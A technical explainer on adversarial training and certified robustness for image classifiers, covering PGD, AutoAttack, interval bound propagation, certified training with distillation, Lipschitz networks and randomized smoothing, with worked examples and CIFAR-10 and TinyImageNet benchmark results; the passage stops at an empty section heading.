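# Provable robustness guarantees for adversarial training: what they cover and how they hold up against practical attacks

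## Adversarial training, certificates and certified accuracy

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The alteration can be too small for a person to notice. For example, an image classifier that recognises a horse may answer "dog" after an attacker shifts each pixel slightly. Adversarial training, the most widely studied defence, trains a model on these inputs so that it learns to classify them correctly. Certified defences add a mathematical proof. The proof may show that no alteration of a stated kind can change the model's answer on a given input, or that the model's average loss (the error measure that training tries to reduce) stays below a stated figure.

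Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, with 10,000 set aside for testing. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, an ordinary network classifies 94.78% of the unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy falls to 0% when an attacker may change every pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. The best adversarially trained model on the list scores 93.68% on unaltered images and 73.71% under attack. Most defended models lose more accuracy on unaltered images than this one does. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 96 defended models with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture and found them 7.59 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images, on average.

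The 73.71% is the share of images on which every attack tried so far has failed. Nobody has proved that the model resists all attacks on these images, so a better attack could lower the figure.

### Perturbation sets and norms

A claim of robustness means little without an exact list of the alterations it covers. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write this list as a set S of perturbations δ, any of which the attacker may add to the input x. Usually S contains every δ whose size is at most some budget ε, and the meaning of "size" depends on the norm:

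- The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. With a budget of 8/255 the attacker may alter every pixel, but none by more than 8/255.
- The l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, so the attacker can concentrate the budget on a few pixels or spread it thinly over all of them.
- The l0 norm counts the coordinates that changed and ignores how far each one moved.

The permitted region around an input is called a ball, whatever its shape. In two dimensions, the l2 ball is a disc and the l-infinity ball is a square.

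These norms are an imperfect proxy for the condition that the altered image still shows the same thing, which is much harder to write down. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees may change many pixel values by far more than 8/255, but the photograph still shows the same object. Some images inside the ball also no longer fit their label. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best model. From this small study, they estimated that about 10% of all attacked images at 8/255 no longer fit the original label. A classifier that always agreed with human judgement would therefore score about 90% on this benchmark.

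### The min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for model parameters θ that make the loss L(θ, x, y) small on average, where x is an input and y its correct label. Mądry and colleagues let the attacker move first:

> min over θ of E [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over the data distribution. The attacker solves the inner maximization, finding the most damaging permitted change to a single input, and the trainer solves the outer minimization. If training brought the whole expression close to zero, the model would resist practically every perturbation in S, because the loss at any permitted δ can't exceed the maximum.

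The difficulty is the inner maximum. For a deep network the loss has many separate peaks over S, and no cheap method is sure to find the highest. The usual substitute is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point in the permitted region, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, moves every coordinate a small step α in whichever direction raises the loss, and pulls the result back into the region if it has strayed outside. For the l-infinity norm one step is

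> new x = Π( x + α · sign(∇L(θ, x, y)) )

where Π stands for the pulling back. Bartoldson and colleagues take ten such steps per image during training, then update θ on the altered image.

Every point that PGD visits is a permitted alteration, so the loss it reaches is at most the true maximum and may be well below it. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, describe adversarial training as minimising a lower bound on the worst-case loss and certified training as minimising an upper bound, which can be computed, for example, by passing intervals through the network instead of single values. A small upper bound guarantees that the worst-case loss is small, but a small lower bound does not, because PGD may have missed an alteration with a much larger loss.

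To test how much this matters in practice, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD, though they conceded that isolated maxima with higher loss might exist. The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own CIFAR-10 model, whose robust accuracy fell only from 47.04% to 44.04% under stronger tests three years later. On their model for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the strongest single attack in those tests used no gradients.

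### AutoAttack

These tests come from *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020). The suite, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts the model as failing on an image if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically and use different loss functions. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the image that alters the model's prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, searches at random using only the model's output scores.

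Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 published models without random components. In all but one case it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and in 13 cases the drop exceeded ten percentage points. This is partly because when a network puts nearly all its probability on the correct class, the gradient of the usual loss becomes so small that computer arithmetic rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. One CIFAR-10 defence with a published robust accuracy of 31.4% still classified 89.48% of the images correctly under PGD with the usual loss, but none under PGD with the other loss.

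AutoAttack has since become the standard suite, and Bunzel still calls it widely accepted in 2026, but its designers meant it as a minimum. RobustBench also records results from adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with full knowledge of the defence, and these sometimes give lower accuracy. The model with the highest AutoAttack score on the CIFAR-10 list drops from 75.28% to 73.10% under an adaptive attack. An older defence originally reported 52.4%, fell to 18.5% under AutoAttack and now stands at 7.4%. Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after a stated attack, so it depends on which attack is used.

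### Certificates

A certificate is a proof that the model gives the same answer at every point in the perturbation set around one input. A verifier is a program that tries to construct this proof. Its task is to find the smallest margin, over all points in the set, by which the score of the correct class exceeds the score of any other class. If that margin is positive, no perturbation in the set can change the answer.

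Li, Xie and Li (2020) note in their survey *SoK* that finding the exact minimum margin is NP-complete. In the worst case, the known exact methods take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Verifiers that compute this minimum exactly are called complete, and if one finishes without a proof, an adversarial example must exist. Incomplete verifiers save time by computing a lower bound on the margin. If that bound is negative, either the input is vulnerable or the bound is too loose. Randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input, gives probabilistic certificates, which hold with a chosen probability such as 99.9%.

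The certified radius of an input is the radius of the largest ball around it for which a method can supply a certificate. It never exceeds the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and with a loose method it can be much smaller. A certificate proves that the model's prediction is constant within the ball but not that it is correct, so certified accuracy counts only the test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate at the stated radius. Delattre and Cao (2025), in *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks*, write certified accuracy as a function of ε that never increases as ε grows. A certified accuracy figure cannot be interpreted without its norm and radius.

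### A linear classifier, worked through

For example, a classifier might multiply a two-dimensional input by weights w = (2, −1) and answer "positive" when the resulting score is above zero. The input x = (1, 0.5) then has score 2 × 1 − 0.5 = 1.5.

An attacker with an l-infinity budget ε lowers the score most by moving each coordinate the full ε against the sign of its weight. The first coordinate goes down and the second goes up, which lowers the score by 2ε + ε = 3ε. In *Mathematics of Data*, Cevher (2023) derives the general rule that the largest possible change to a linear score is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The score therefore reaches zero at ε = 1.5/3 = 0.5, which is the l-infinity radius of x. With an l2 budget, the best move is directly opposite to w and lowers the score by ε√5, so the l2 radius is 1.5/√5 ≈ 0.67. Under the l0 norm there is nothing to certify, because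 the size of each change is unrestricted and setting the first coordinate to 0 already lowers the score to −0.5.

Both radii are exact because the gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere. One gradient step therefore finds the worst-case perturbation, and the certified radius equals the size of the smallest successful attack. Deep networks lose this property, but they are still vulnerable to the effect of dimension in the formula, where small changes to many coordinates add up to a large change in the score. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so if a linear classifier gave each of them a weight of size 0.1, a change of 8/255 per coordinate could shift the score by 9.6.

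Rotating x anticlockwise about the origin by about 36.87 degrees moves it to (0.5, 1), where the score is exactly zero, and a turn of just over 36.9 degrees flips the label. The rotated point is then slightly more than 0.5 from x in the l-infinity norm and about 0.71 away in the l2 norm. It lies outside both balls, so it contradicts neither certificate. A clockwise turn of 90 degrees moves x much further, to (0.5, −1), but raises the score to 2. The distance a rotation moves a point is therefore a bad guide to whether the label will change, and a guarantee that covers rotations needs its own proof.

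### Between the proof and the attack

For one model, one test set and one perturbation set, three quantities stand in a fixed order:

> certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy

True robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly at every point of the perturbation set. It is usually infeasible to compute for a large network, but certified accuracy gives a lower bound and accuracy under attack gives an upper bound. The lower bound holds because every input with a valid certificate belongs to that share, and the upper bound holds because every input in that share survives every attack.

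Proved accuracy and accuracy under attack sometimes place tight bounds on a model's true robust accuracy. RobustBench lists a CIFAR-10 model with a proved accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255 and an AutoAttack accuracy of 32.64%, which leaves 40 of 10,000 images undecided. No future attack inside that perturbation set can reduce the model's accuracy below 32.24%. However, the model classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. On MNIST, Croce and Hein attacked a model with a proved accuracy of 93.32% and reduced its accuracy to 93.96%. Its published empirical figure had been 96.38%, so most of the original gap came from a weak attack.

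In other cases the gap is nearly as large as it can be. Melis and colleagues adversarially trained a "teacher" network on CIFAR-10 and used it to guide the certified training of a "student" with the same architecture. The two networks compare as follows at a radius of 2/255.

| Model | Unaltered images | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (adversarial training) | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
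| Student (certified training) | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |

The teacher's score of zero is extrapolated from the first ten images, none of which the verifier could prove robust within a limit of 1,000 seconds. The score probably reflects a failure of proof rather than a fragile teacher, since Li and colleagues observe that complete verification, where a network is small enough to allow it, often certifies high robustness for models with strong empirical defences. The teacher's true robust accuracy could still be anywhere up to 72.41%, while the student's is at least 65.08%.

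Jung and Szyller (2026) note in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* that a single counterexample inside the certified radius refutes a certificate, but that no single adversarial example can refute an empirical accuracy of 70%, because that figure already allows for failures on 30% of inputs.

### Guarantees about inputs, distributions and training procedures

Papers use "provable robustness" for theorems about quite different things. Each certificate above concerns one input and one trained model, and it holds for any data distribution because the proof does not use the distribution.

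Other theorems bound the average loss on every data distribution close to the observed one. "Close" often means within a Wasserstein ball, the set of distributions reachable by moving probability mass a bounded average distance. Because only the average shift is limited, an attacker allowed to shift inputs by 0.1 on average can leave nine in ten unchanged and shift the tenth by 1.0. These theorems therefore give no guarantee for any particular input.

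Some theorems about training itself also assume that the data follow a specified distribution, and show that a given procedure, run on enough samples, will probably produce a model with low robust error. Such a theorem can explain why adversarial training works at all, but it applies to a real data set only as far as the data resemble the assumed distribution.

Certified accuracy is an average of per-input results, so it depends on the distribution of the inputs. A score of 65% on 10,000 test images estimates, to within about one percentage point, the share of new images that the model will classify correctly and provably, provided they come from the same distribution as the test set. If they come from a different camera or country, the estimate no longer applies. The user can still run the verifier on each new image, but can learn only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct, because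 the correct label is unknown. Results on deliberately chosen inputs can also be far from the average. Jung and Szyller gave wrong labels to 1% of the training images, picked because they lay near a decision boundary, and then attacked an adversarially trained model at 8/255. The attack restored the original label on 91.10% of the relabelled images that the model had learned, compared with a success rate of 36.82% on ordinary images. Relabelled images are artificial and easy to attack, but their vulnerability could not be inferred from the average.

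In federated learning, the data stay with many clients, such as phones or hospitals, which train a shared model together. In each round of the basic algorithm, federated averaging, a server sends the current weights to the clients, each client trains on its own data, and the server replaces the old weights with the average of the returned ones, usually giving more influence to clients with more data. For adversarial training, each client can run PGD on its own inputs before it updates. Averaging produces a new function, so a certificate that a client computed for its local model does not apply to the averaged model. The clients' data distributions may also differ, in which case a certified accuracy measured on the pooled data may not describe any single client well.

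## Certified training against small changes to every pixel

Adversarially trained networks are hard to certify because the bounds a verifier computes on their outputs are usually too loose to prove robustness. For each training image, certified training computes guaranteed bounds on the network's outputs over the whole l-infinity ball and adjusts the weights to improve them. Most methods for this norm use interval bound propagation (IBP), the bounding method that takes the least computation.

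### Interval bound propagation

IBP replaces every number in the network with an interval that is certain to contain it. Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

> y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

ReLU is a common activation function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. At the input (1, 1) the output is 2 − 0 = 2. If an attacker may move each coordinate by up to ε = 0.1, both inputs lie between 0.9 and 1.1, and IBP works forward from there:

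1. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies in [1.8, 2.2] and the difference x₁ − x₂ lies in [−0.2, 0.2].
2. ReLU never decreases, so it's enough to apply it to the two ends of each interval. This gives [1.8, 2.2] and [0, 0.2].
3. The output is at least 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6 and at most 2.2 − 0 = 2.2.

The true minimum of y is 1.8, because y simplifies to 2x₂ when x₁ is at least x₂ and to x₁ + x₂ otherwise, and neither can fall below 1.8. IBP gives a lower bound of 1.6 because it treats the two hidden units as independent, combining the smallest possible sum, which needs x₁ = 0.9, with the largest possible difference, which needs x₁ = 1.1. If the classifier labels an input "positive" whenever y is above 1.7, this input is robust but IBP can't certify it.

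For a general layer with weights W and biases b, it is convenient to store each interval as a centre μ and a half-width r:

> new μ = Wμ + b  new r = |W| r

Here |W| is the matrix of absolute weights. Effects that would cancel in the real network add up in the half-width, so the error accumulates from layer to layer. At the last layer, IBP gives a lower bound on every margin. Certified training minimises the loss computed from these lower bounds, which is an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Melis and colleagues estimate that one step of this training takes about as much computation as two ordinary training steps, compared with eleven for adversarial training with ten-step PGD.

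### Why loose bounds trained better networks

Tighter bounds than IBP existed from the beginning. In 2018 Wong and Kolter trained networks on bounds from a convex relaxation, which replaces each ReLU with a simpler region that contains it. If a unit's input lies between −0.2 and 0.2, as in the example, a straight line drawn between the ReLU's values at the two ends lies above the function everywhere in between. This gives ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1, and substituting it into the network gives

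> y ≥ 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.1 ≥ 1.7

The bound improves from 1.6 to 1.7 because the relaxation tracks x₁ across both units, but that still doesn't prove that y is above 1.7.

According to *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026), Gowal and colleagues then made training on plain IBP bounds work, but had to raise ε slowly from zero over hundreds of passes through the data to keep it stable. The paper also describes CROWN-IBP, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2020. This method uses IBP for the hidden layers and a linear relaxation called CROWN for the output, then shifts towards pure IBP bounds as training proceeds.

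Training with a tighter bound often doesn't produce a better network. In a benchmark by Mao and colleagues whose results Kaulen and colleagues reproduce, IBP reached a certified accuracy of 35.28% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, while the tighter CROWN-IBP reached 32.59%. Melis and colleagues cite two explanations from earlier work. Jovanović and colleagues found that tighter relaxations make the training loss less continuous and harder to optimise. Mao and colleagues found that IBP training, unlike training with other bounds, tightens the network's IBP bounds. The initial slack therefore matters less than it seems, because training can remove much of it. In the toy network, the slack comes from x₁ affecting both hidden units in ways that cancel, and an IBP loss penalises weights of this kind. This probably lowers the network's ordinary accuracy, since cancellation is also useful for representing functions.

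The advantage of loose bounds depends on the radius. When Kaulen and colleagues carefully tuned CROWN-IBP and IBP at 2/255, CROWN-IBP reached 76.78% standard accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) and 59.86% certified accuracy, compared with 71.40% and 55.54% for IBP. The best CROWN-IBP settings kept some weight on the tighter bounds until the end of training at 2/255, but almost none at 8/255.

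### Mixing attacks with bounds

Since PGD underestimates the worst-case loss and IBP overestimates it, the methods that now lead on ReLU networks aim for something in between.

SABR, which Müller and colleagues introduced in 2023, runs an attack and then applies IBP only to a small box around the point the attack found. In the toy example, an attack might reach (0.9, 0.9), where y = 1.8. A box of half-width 0.02 must be centred at (0.92, 0.92) to stay inside the permitted region. IBP on this box gives a lower bound of 1.76, which is much closer to the true minimum than 1.6. However, the box leaves out most of the permitted region, and in general its bound guarantees nothing there.

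De Palma, Bunel and colleagues proposed two simpler mixtures in 2024. Write m_adv for the margins at the point the attack found, m_IBP for the lower bounds from IBP, and α for a weight between 0 and 1:

> CC-IBP: loss( (1 − α) · m_adv + α · m_IBP )
>
> MTL-IBP: (1 − α) · loss(m_adv) + α · loss(m_IBP)

CC-IBP mixes the attack and IBP margins and then computes the loss, while MTL-IBP computes a loss from each margin and then mixes the losses. With the threshold at 1.7, the toy input has an attack margin of 0.1 and an IBP margin of −0.1. At α = 0.5 the CC-IBP margin is zero, so the loss is the same as for an input on the decision boundary.

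De Palma, Bunel and colleagues call a loss "expressive" if it equals the attack loss at α = 0, equals the IBP loss at α = 1, and rises continuously in between. SABR's loss is also expressive, with the relative size of the box serving as α. The best α varies a great deal. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) used 0.5 for CC-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 but only 0.01 at 2/255, where the method is close to plain adversarial training. Even a 1% weight on the IBP margins can have a large effect, because those margins can be extremely negative in a deep network.

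Except at α = 1, none of these losses is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss. A low training loss therefore does not prove that the network is robust, so a verifier has to prove it after training.

### Branch-and-bound verification

The usual verifier is a branch-and-bound program. It picks a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative and splits the problem into two cases, so that the ReLU is linear in each.

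The toy network has one such unit, ReLU(x₁ − x₂). If x₁ ≤ x₂, the unit outputs zero and y = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 1.8. If x₁ ≥ x₂, it outputs x₁ − x₂ and y = 2x₂, which is also at least 1.8. Both lower bounds exceed the threshold of 1.7, so splitting on this one unit certifies an input that IBP and the convex relaxation could not.

With k undecided units, a verifier may have to check up to 2ᵏ cases. Practical verifiers use linear relaxations to rule out whole groups of cases, and they stop after a time limit. De Palma first tries the fast methods IBP and CROWN, and runs PGD to look for an easy counterexample. Any image still undecided goes to branch-and-bound for up to 600 seconds and counts as uncertified if the time runs out.

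Branch-and-bound splitting raises certified accuracy much more at small radii. In figures collected by Kaulen and colleagues, the published MTL-IBP model at 2/255 has a certified accuracy of 51.35% with CROWN alone and 63.24% with branch-and-bound. At 8/255, the figures are 34.64% and 35.44%. The larger α at 8/255 probably explains the smaller gain, because it produces networks whose simple bounds are already tight.

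Verification can take longer than training. De Palma estimates that verifying one CIFAR-10 model at 2/255 takes about 30 hours, after less than five hours of training, and accepts that this rules out checking each input in real time. The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, which computers only approximate, so rounding error can in principle invalidate a certificate.

### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

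Certified training still greatly reduces standard accuracy. To recover some of it, De Palma used distillation, in which a "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher". In this method, CC-Dist, the teacher is a seven-layer convolutional network adversarially trained with ten-step PGD. A student with the same architecture is then trained on the CC-IBP loss plus a penalty for departing from the teacher's features, which are the activations just before the final layer.

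The penalty uses the same mixture as CC-IBP. For each feature i, the program computes a lower value lᵢ and an upper value uᵢ by combining the student's feature at the attacked image, with weight 1 − α, and its IBP bounds, with weight α. If tᵢ is the teacher's feature on the unaltered image, the full loss is

> CC-IBP loss + β · Σᵢ max( (lᵢ − tᵢ)², (uᵢ − tᵢ)² )

At α = 0 this pulls the student's features on the attacked image towards the teacher's features, and at α = 1 it pulls the student's whole range of possible features towards them. De Palma always set β to 5 divided by the number of features.

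The experiments covered CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet (200 classes) and a version of ImageNet shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels (1,000 classes). Each figure below is an average over six training runs.

| Data set and radius | Method | Standard | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-Dist | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% |
| | CC-IBP | 79.83% | 69.03% | 63.51% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-Dist | 55.18% | 36.40% | 35.05% |
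| | CC-IBP | 54.13% | 36.06% | 34.89% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 43.86% | 32.30% | 27.61% |
| | CC-IBP | 41.31% | 30.00% | 26.45% |
| ImageNet at 64 pixels, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 28.62% | 18.35% | 14.12% |
| | CC-IBP | 26.41% | 16.75% | 13.56% |

The teacher helps on every data set, though at 8/255 only the gain in standard accuracy exceeds the variation between runs. The teacher's robustness also matters. When De Palma replaced the robust teacher with an ordinarily trained one at 2/255, the student's standard accuracy hardly changed, but its certified accuracy fell from 64.60% to 62.52%, below that of a CC-IBP model with no teacher.

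Melis and colleagues take a simpler route in AD-CERT, the method behind the student in the previous section's comparison. Their student imitates the teacher's output probabilities instead of its features:

> (1 − α) · KL( teacher on x ‖ student on attacked x ) + α · IBP loss

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The usual attack loss keeps falling as the margin grows, whereas the teacher's probabilities set a finite target for the margin. If the teacher gives "horse" a probability of 0.8 and "dog" 0.1, the student's scores for them should differ by ln 8, about 2.1. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother.

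AD-CERT reached certified accuracies of 65.08% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 35.84% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 28.19% on TinyImageNet, each slightly above CC-Dist's best figure. These results show that a loss can work well without being strictly expressive, since AD-CERT's imitation term is not a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

### Certified accuracy as a predictor of accuracy under attack

De Palma also ran the verifier on the teachers. Because branch-and-bound is so slow on adversarially trained networks, the certified figures below cover only the first 500 test images.

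| Data set and radius | Network | Standard | AutoAttack | Certified (500 images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| | Student | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| | Student | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Teacher | 47.18% | 34.17% | 17.4% |
| | Student | 43.78% | 32.30% | 32.6% |
| ImageNet at 64 pixels, 1/255 | Teacher | 40.30% | 25.34% | 0.0% |
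| | Student | 28.17% | 17.87% | 5.6% |

In all four settings the teacher does better under AutoAttack and the student has the higher certified accuracy. Anyone who used certified accuracy to guess which network would hold up better against AutoAttack would have been wrong every time. (The 500 images are not always representative. The last student certifies 13.96% of the full test set, against 5.6% here.)

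As in the previous section's comparison, the teachers' low scores probably reflect the verifier's failure to find proofs, and details of training may affect how often it fails. The TinyImageNet teacher was trained with a heavier penalty on large weights, and the verifier certified about half as many images as survived AutoAttack. The teacher for the larger ImageNet set used the same radius but a penalty one-tenth the size, and the verifier certified none of the 500 images. This comparison is only suggestive, because the data sets also differ in other ways.

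Accuracy under attack and certified accuracy can rank two methods differently even when both, unlike adversarial training, aim for high certified accuracy. Melis and colleagues trained AD-CERT and CC-Dist with the same teacher, code and verifier. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CC-Dist had higher accuracy under AutoAttack (69.97% against 68.38%) but lower certified accuracy (59.80% against 65.20%). The same reversal occurred on TinyImageNet. At 8/255, AD-CERT did better on both measures.

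Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can move in opposite directions within a single method. When Melis and colleagues lowered α step by step for AD-CERT on TinyImageNet, accuracy under AutoAttack kept rising, while certified accuracy rose for a time and then fell sharply. De Palma saw a similar pattern at 2/255 when increasing the weight on the teacher's features.

The choice of verifier also matters, because it can change which training method ranks higher on certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues retrained several published models at 2/255 and checked them with CROWN alone. Plain IBP had higher certified accuracy than MTL-IBP (53.21% to 50.09%), even though MTL-IBP had much higher accuracy under attack (68.76% to 57.50%). The original papers used branch-and-bound, a stronger verifier, for MTL-IBP. In those results, MTL-IBP had the higher certified accuracy (63.24% to 52.85%),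 consistent with its lead under attack.

Certified accuracy predicts robust accuracy better when the network was trained for verification and the radius is large. For CC-Dist at 8/255, certified accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy differ by only 1.35 percentage points on average, so the true robust accuracy, which lies between them, is known almost exactly. At 2/255 the gap is 6.19 points. For an adversarially trained network, certified accuracy can be nearly useless for predicting robust accuracy.

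A certificate still rules out future attacks inside the ball. It doesn't cover larger changes, which Shadow Attack used to fool CROWN-IBP models.

### How much of the progress is tuning

The differences between recent methods are small, and training details can easily outweigh them. On CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, AD-CERT improved on the previous best certified accuracy for ReLU networks by 0.37 percentage points on average. De Palma reported a certified accuracy of 64.60% for CC-Dist at 2/255, but Melis and colleagues got 59.80% when they reimplemented it with the same α and the same penalty on large weights. They think the main remaining difference between the two versions is the teacher, and acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the gap.

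Kaulen and colleagues argue that comparing one configuration per method is misleading because each method can trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy. They instead compare Pareto fronts, which consist of configurations where no other configuration improves one of the two accuracies without lowering the other. For each method and benchmark, they ran three automated searches of 100 training runs each over all the important settings, including learning rates, schedules and the radius used in training. They used verifiers that need little compute during the searches, then checked the best candidates with branch-and-bound.

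On TinyImageNet the older methods improved considerably. The best earlier SABR result that De Palma lists is 38.68% standard and 25.85% certified accuracy, and the search found a SABR model with 40.61% and 28.86%. That model beats AD-CERT's 40.06% and 28.19% without using a teacher. Retuned MTL-IBP reached 39.75% standard and 30.67% certified accuracy. CC-Dist still has higher standard accuracy, at 43.78%, but nobody has yet tuned the distillation methods with a search of this size, so it isn't clear how much the teacher adds to a well-tuned method.

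There has been little progress at 8/255. Properly tuned plain IBP reached 52.59% standard and 35.09% certified accuracy, compared with 55.13% and 35.52% for CC-Dist. All four methods in the search contributed to the combined Pareto front. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that IBP-based training has stalled at larger radii.

Kaulen and colleagues also criticise the common practice of choosing settings by their results on the test images. They follow it in their own main results for comparability, and De Palma reports doing the same. When Kaulen and colleagues instead held out a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images for choosing settings, nearly all the models did worse on the test set. Part of the loss may come from having fewer images to train on. Tuning on the test set leaves every individual certificate valid, but it makes certified accuracy an optimistic estimate for new images.

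Verification time may be easier to reduce. Cutting the time limit from 1,000 seconds per image to 100 did not change the CIFAR-10 fronts, and it reduced the total verification time for MTL-IBP at 2/255 from 1,311 hours to 208.

### Networks with a built-in bound

SortNet, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2022, has the highest certified accuracy at 8/255 in these comparisons. Its architecture limits how fast its outputs can change, and it needs neither IBP nor branch-and-bound.

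A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. If a classifier is 1-Lipschitz in the l-infinity norm, changing each pixel by at most ε changes each class score by at most ε. At worst, the top score falls by ε and a rival rises by ε, so the predicted class can't change if the margin between the top two scores is greater than 2ε. For ε = 8/255, the margin must exceed 16/255, or about 0.063. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives the corresponding rule for other norms.

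*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) notes that when a network's Lipschitz constant is known, certifying an image takes no more computation than classifying it once. Every standard feed-forward network without attention layers has a Lipschitz constant, but after ordinary training nobody knows its value. A useful design has to fix the constant in advance and still leave the network flexible enough to learn large margins.

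SortNet builds on units that output the l-infinity distance between their input and a stored vector. If each input coordinate changes by at most ε, this distance also changes by at most ε, by the triangle inequality. The same bound applies at every later layer, so the output changes by at most ε too. In the toy ReLU network, by contrast, the first layer doubled the half-width of the intervals from 0.1 to 0.2.

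On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, SortNet has a certified accuracy of 40.39%, nearly five percentage points higher than CC-Dist's. Its standard accuracy of 54.84% is almost the same as CC-Dist's. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this radius. CC-Dist does better at smaller radii. At 2/255 it certifies 64.60% to SortNet's 56.94%, and its standard accuracy is almost 14 points higher. Melis and colleagues point out that architectures like SortNet are not smooth and have sparse gradients, which may make them difficult to train.

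Certified accuracy can settle which of two models is more robust only when one model's proved minimum exceeds the other's known maximum. SortNet's certified accuracy of 40.39% on the CIFAR-10 test set at 8/255 is higher than the 36.80% that De Palma's CC-Dist student achieves under AutoAttack, so SortNet is certainly more robust there. SortNet's certified accuracy is also within 1.3 points of the adversarially trained teacher's AutoAttack score, although the teacher classifies far more unaltered images correctly. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, CC-Dist is certainly more robust, because it provably resists every permitted change on 27.88% of images, while SortNet classifies only 25.69% of unaltered images correctly.

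## Randomized smoothing and Lipschitz networks against small Euclidean changes

The verifiers in the previous section trace bounds through every layer, which limits them to fairly small networks. Randomized smoothing uses only the network's predictions. It turns any classifier that remains accurate under random noise into one that is certifiably robust to changes of limited l2 norm, and it produced the first certified classifier for full-size ImageNet photographs.

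An l2 radius of 1 on such a photograph lets an attacker change one colour value by its full range, or 1,000 values by about 8/255 each. An attacker who spreads the change evenly over all 150,528 values can move each by only about 0.66/255.

### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Let f be any classifier, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the input and returns the class that f gives most often:

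> g(x) = the class c with the largest probability P( f(x + noise) = c )

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if f returns the top class A with probability pA and the runner-up B with probability pB, then g answers A everywhere within the l2 distance

> R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) )

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard normal curve with probability p to its left, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64.

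An attacker who moves x by δ also moves the cloud of noisy copies around x by δ. The old and new clouds overlap, so f's outputs on one limit its outputs on the other. The worst case is the classifier that returns A least often on the new cloud, among all those that return A on a share pA of the old one. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a statistical result on the best way to tell two distributions apart, shows that this classifier is linear, with a boundary perpendicular to δ.

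Only the position along δ now matters, which reduces the problem to one dimension. The boundary lies at a distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x. A shift of length r brings the centre of the cloud closer to it by r, so the probability of A is still at least

> Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ )

where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹. By the same argument, the probability of B rises to at most Φ( Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ ). The two bounds meet at r = R. In the example, a shift of 0.3 could lower the probability of A from 0.9 to about 0.75, and a shift of 0.64 could lower it to 0.5.

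The theorem holds for any base classifier f. Cohen and colleagues also proved that pA and pB alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because for any longer perturbation there is a base classifier with the same two probabilities whose smoothed version changes its answer. The formula is exact for linear classifiers. The linear classifier worked through earlier had an l2 radius of about 0.67. Smoothing it with σ = 0.5 gives pA ≈ 0.91, for which the formula also gives 0.67. For a deep network, the true radius can be much larger than R. Similar arguments work for other kinds of noise, including random rotation angles.

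### Sampling, failure probability and cost

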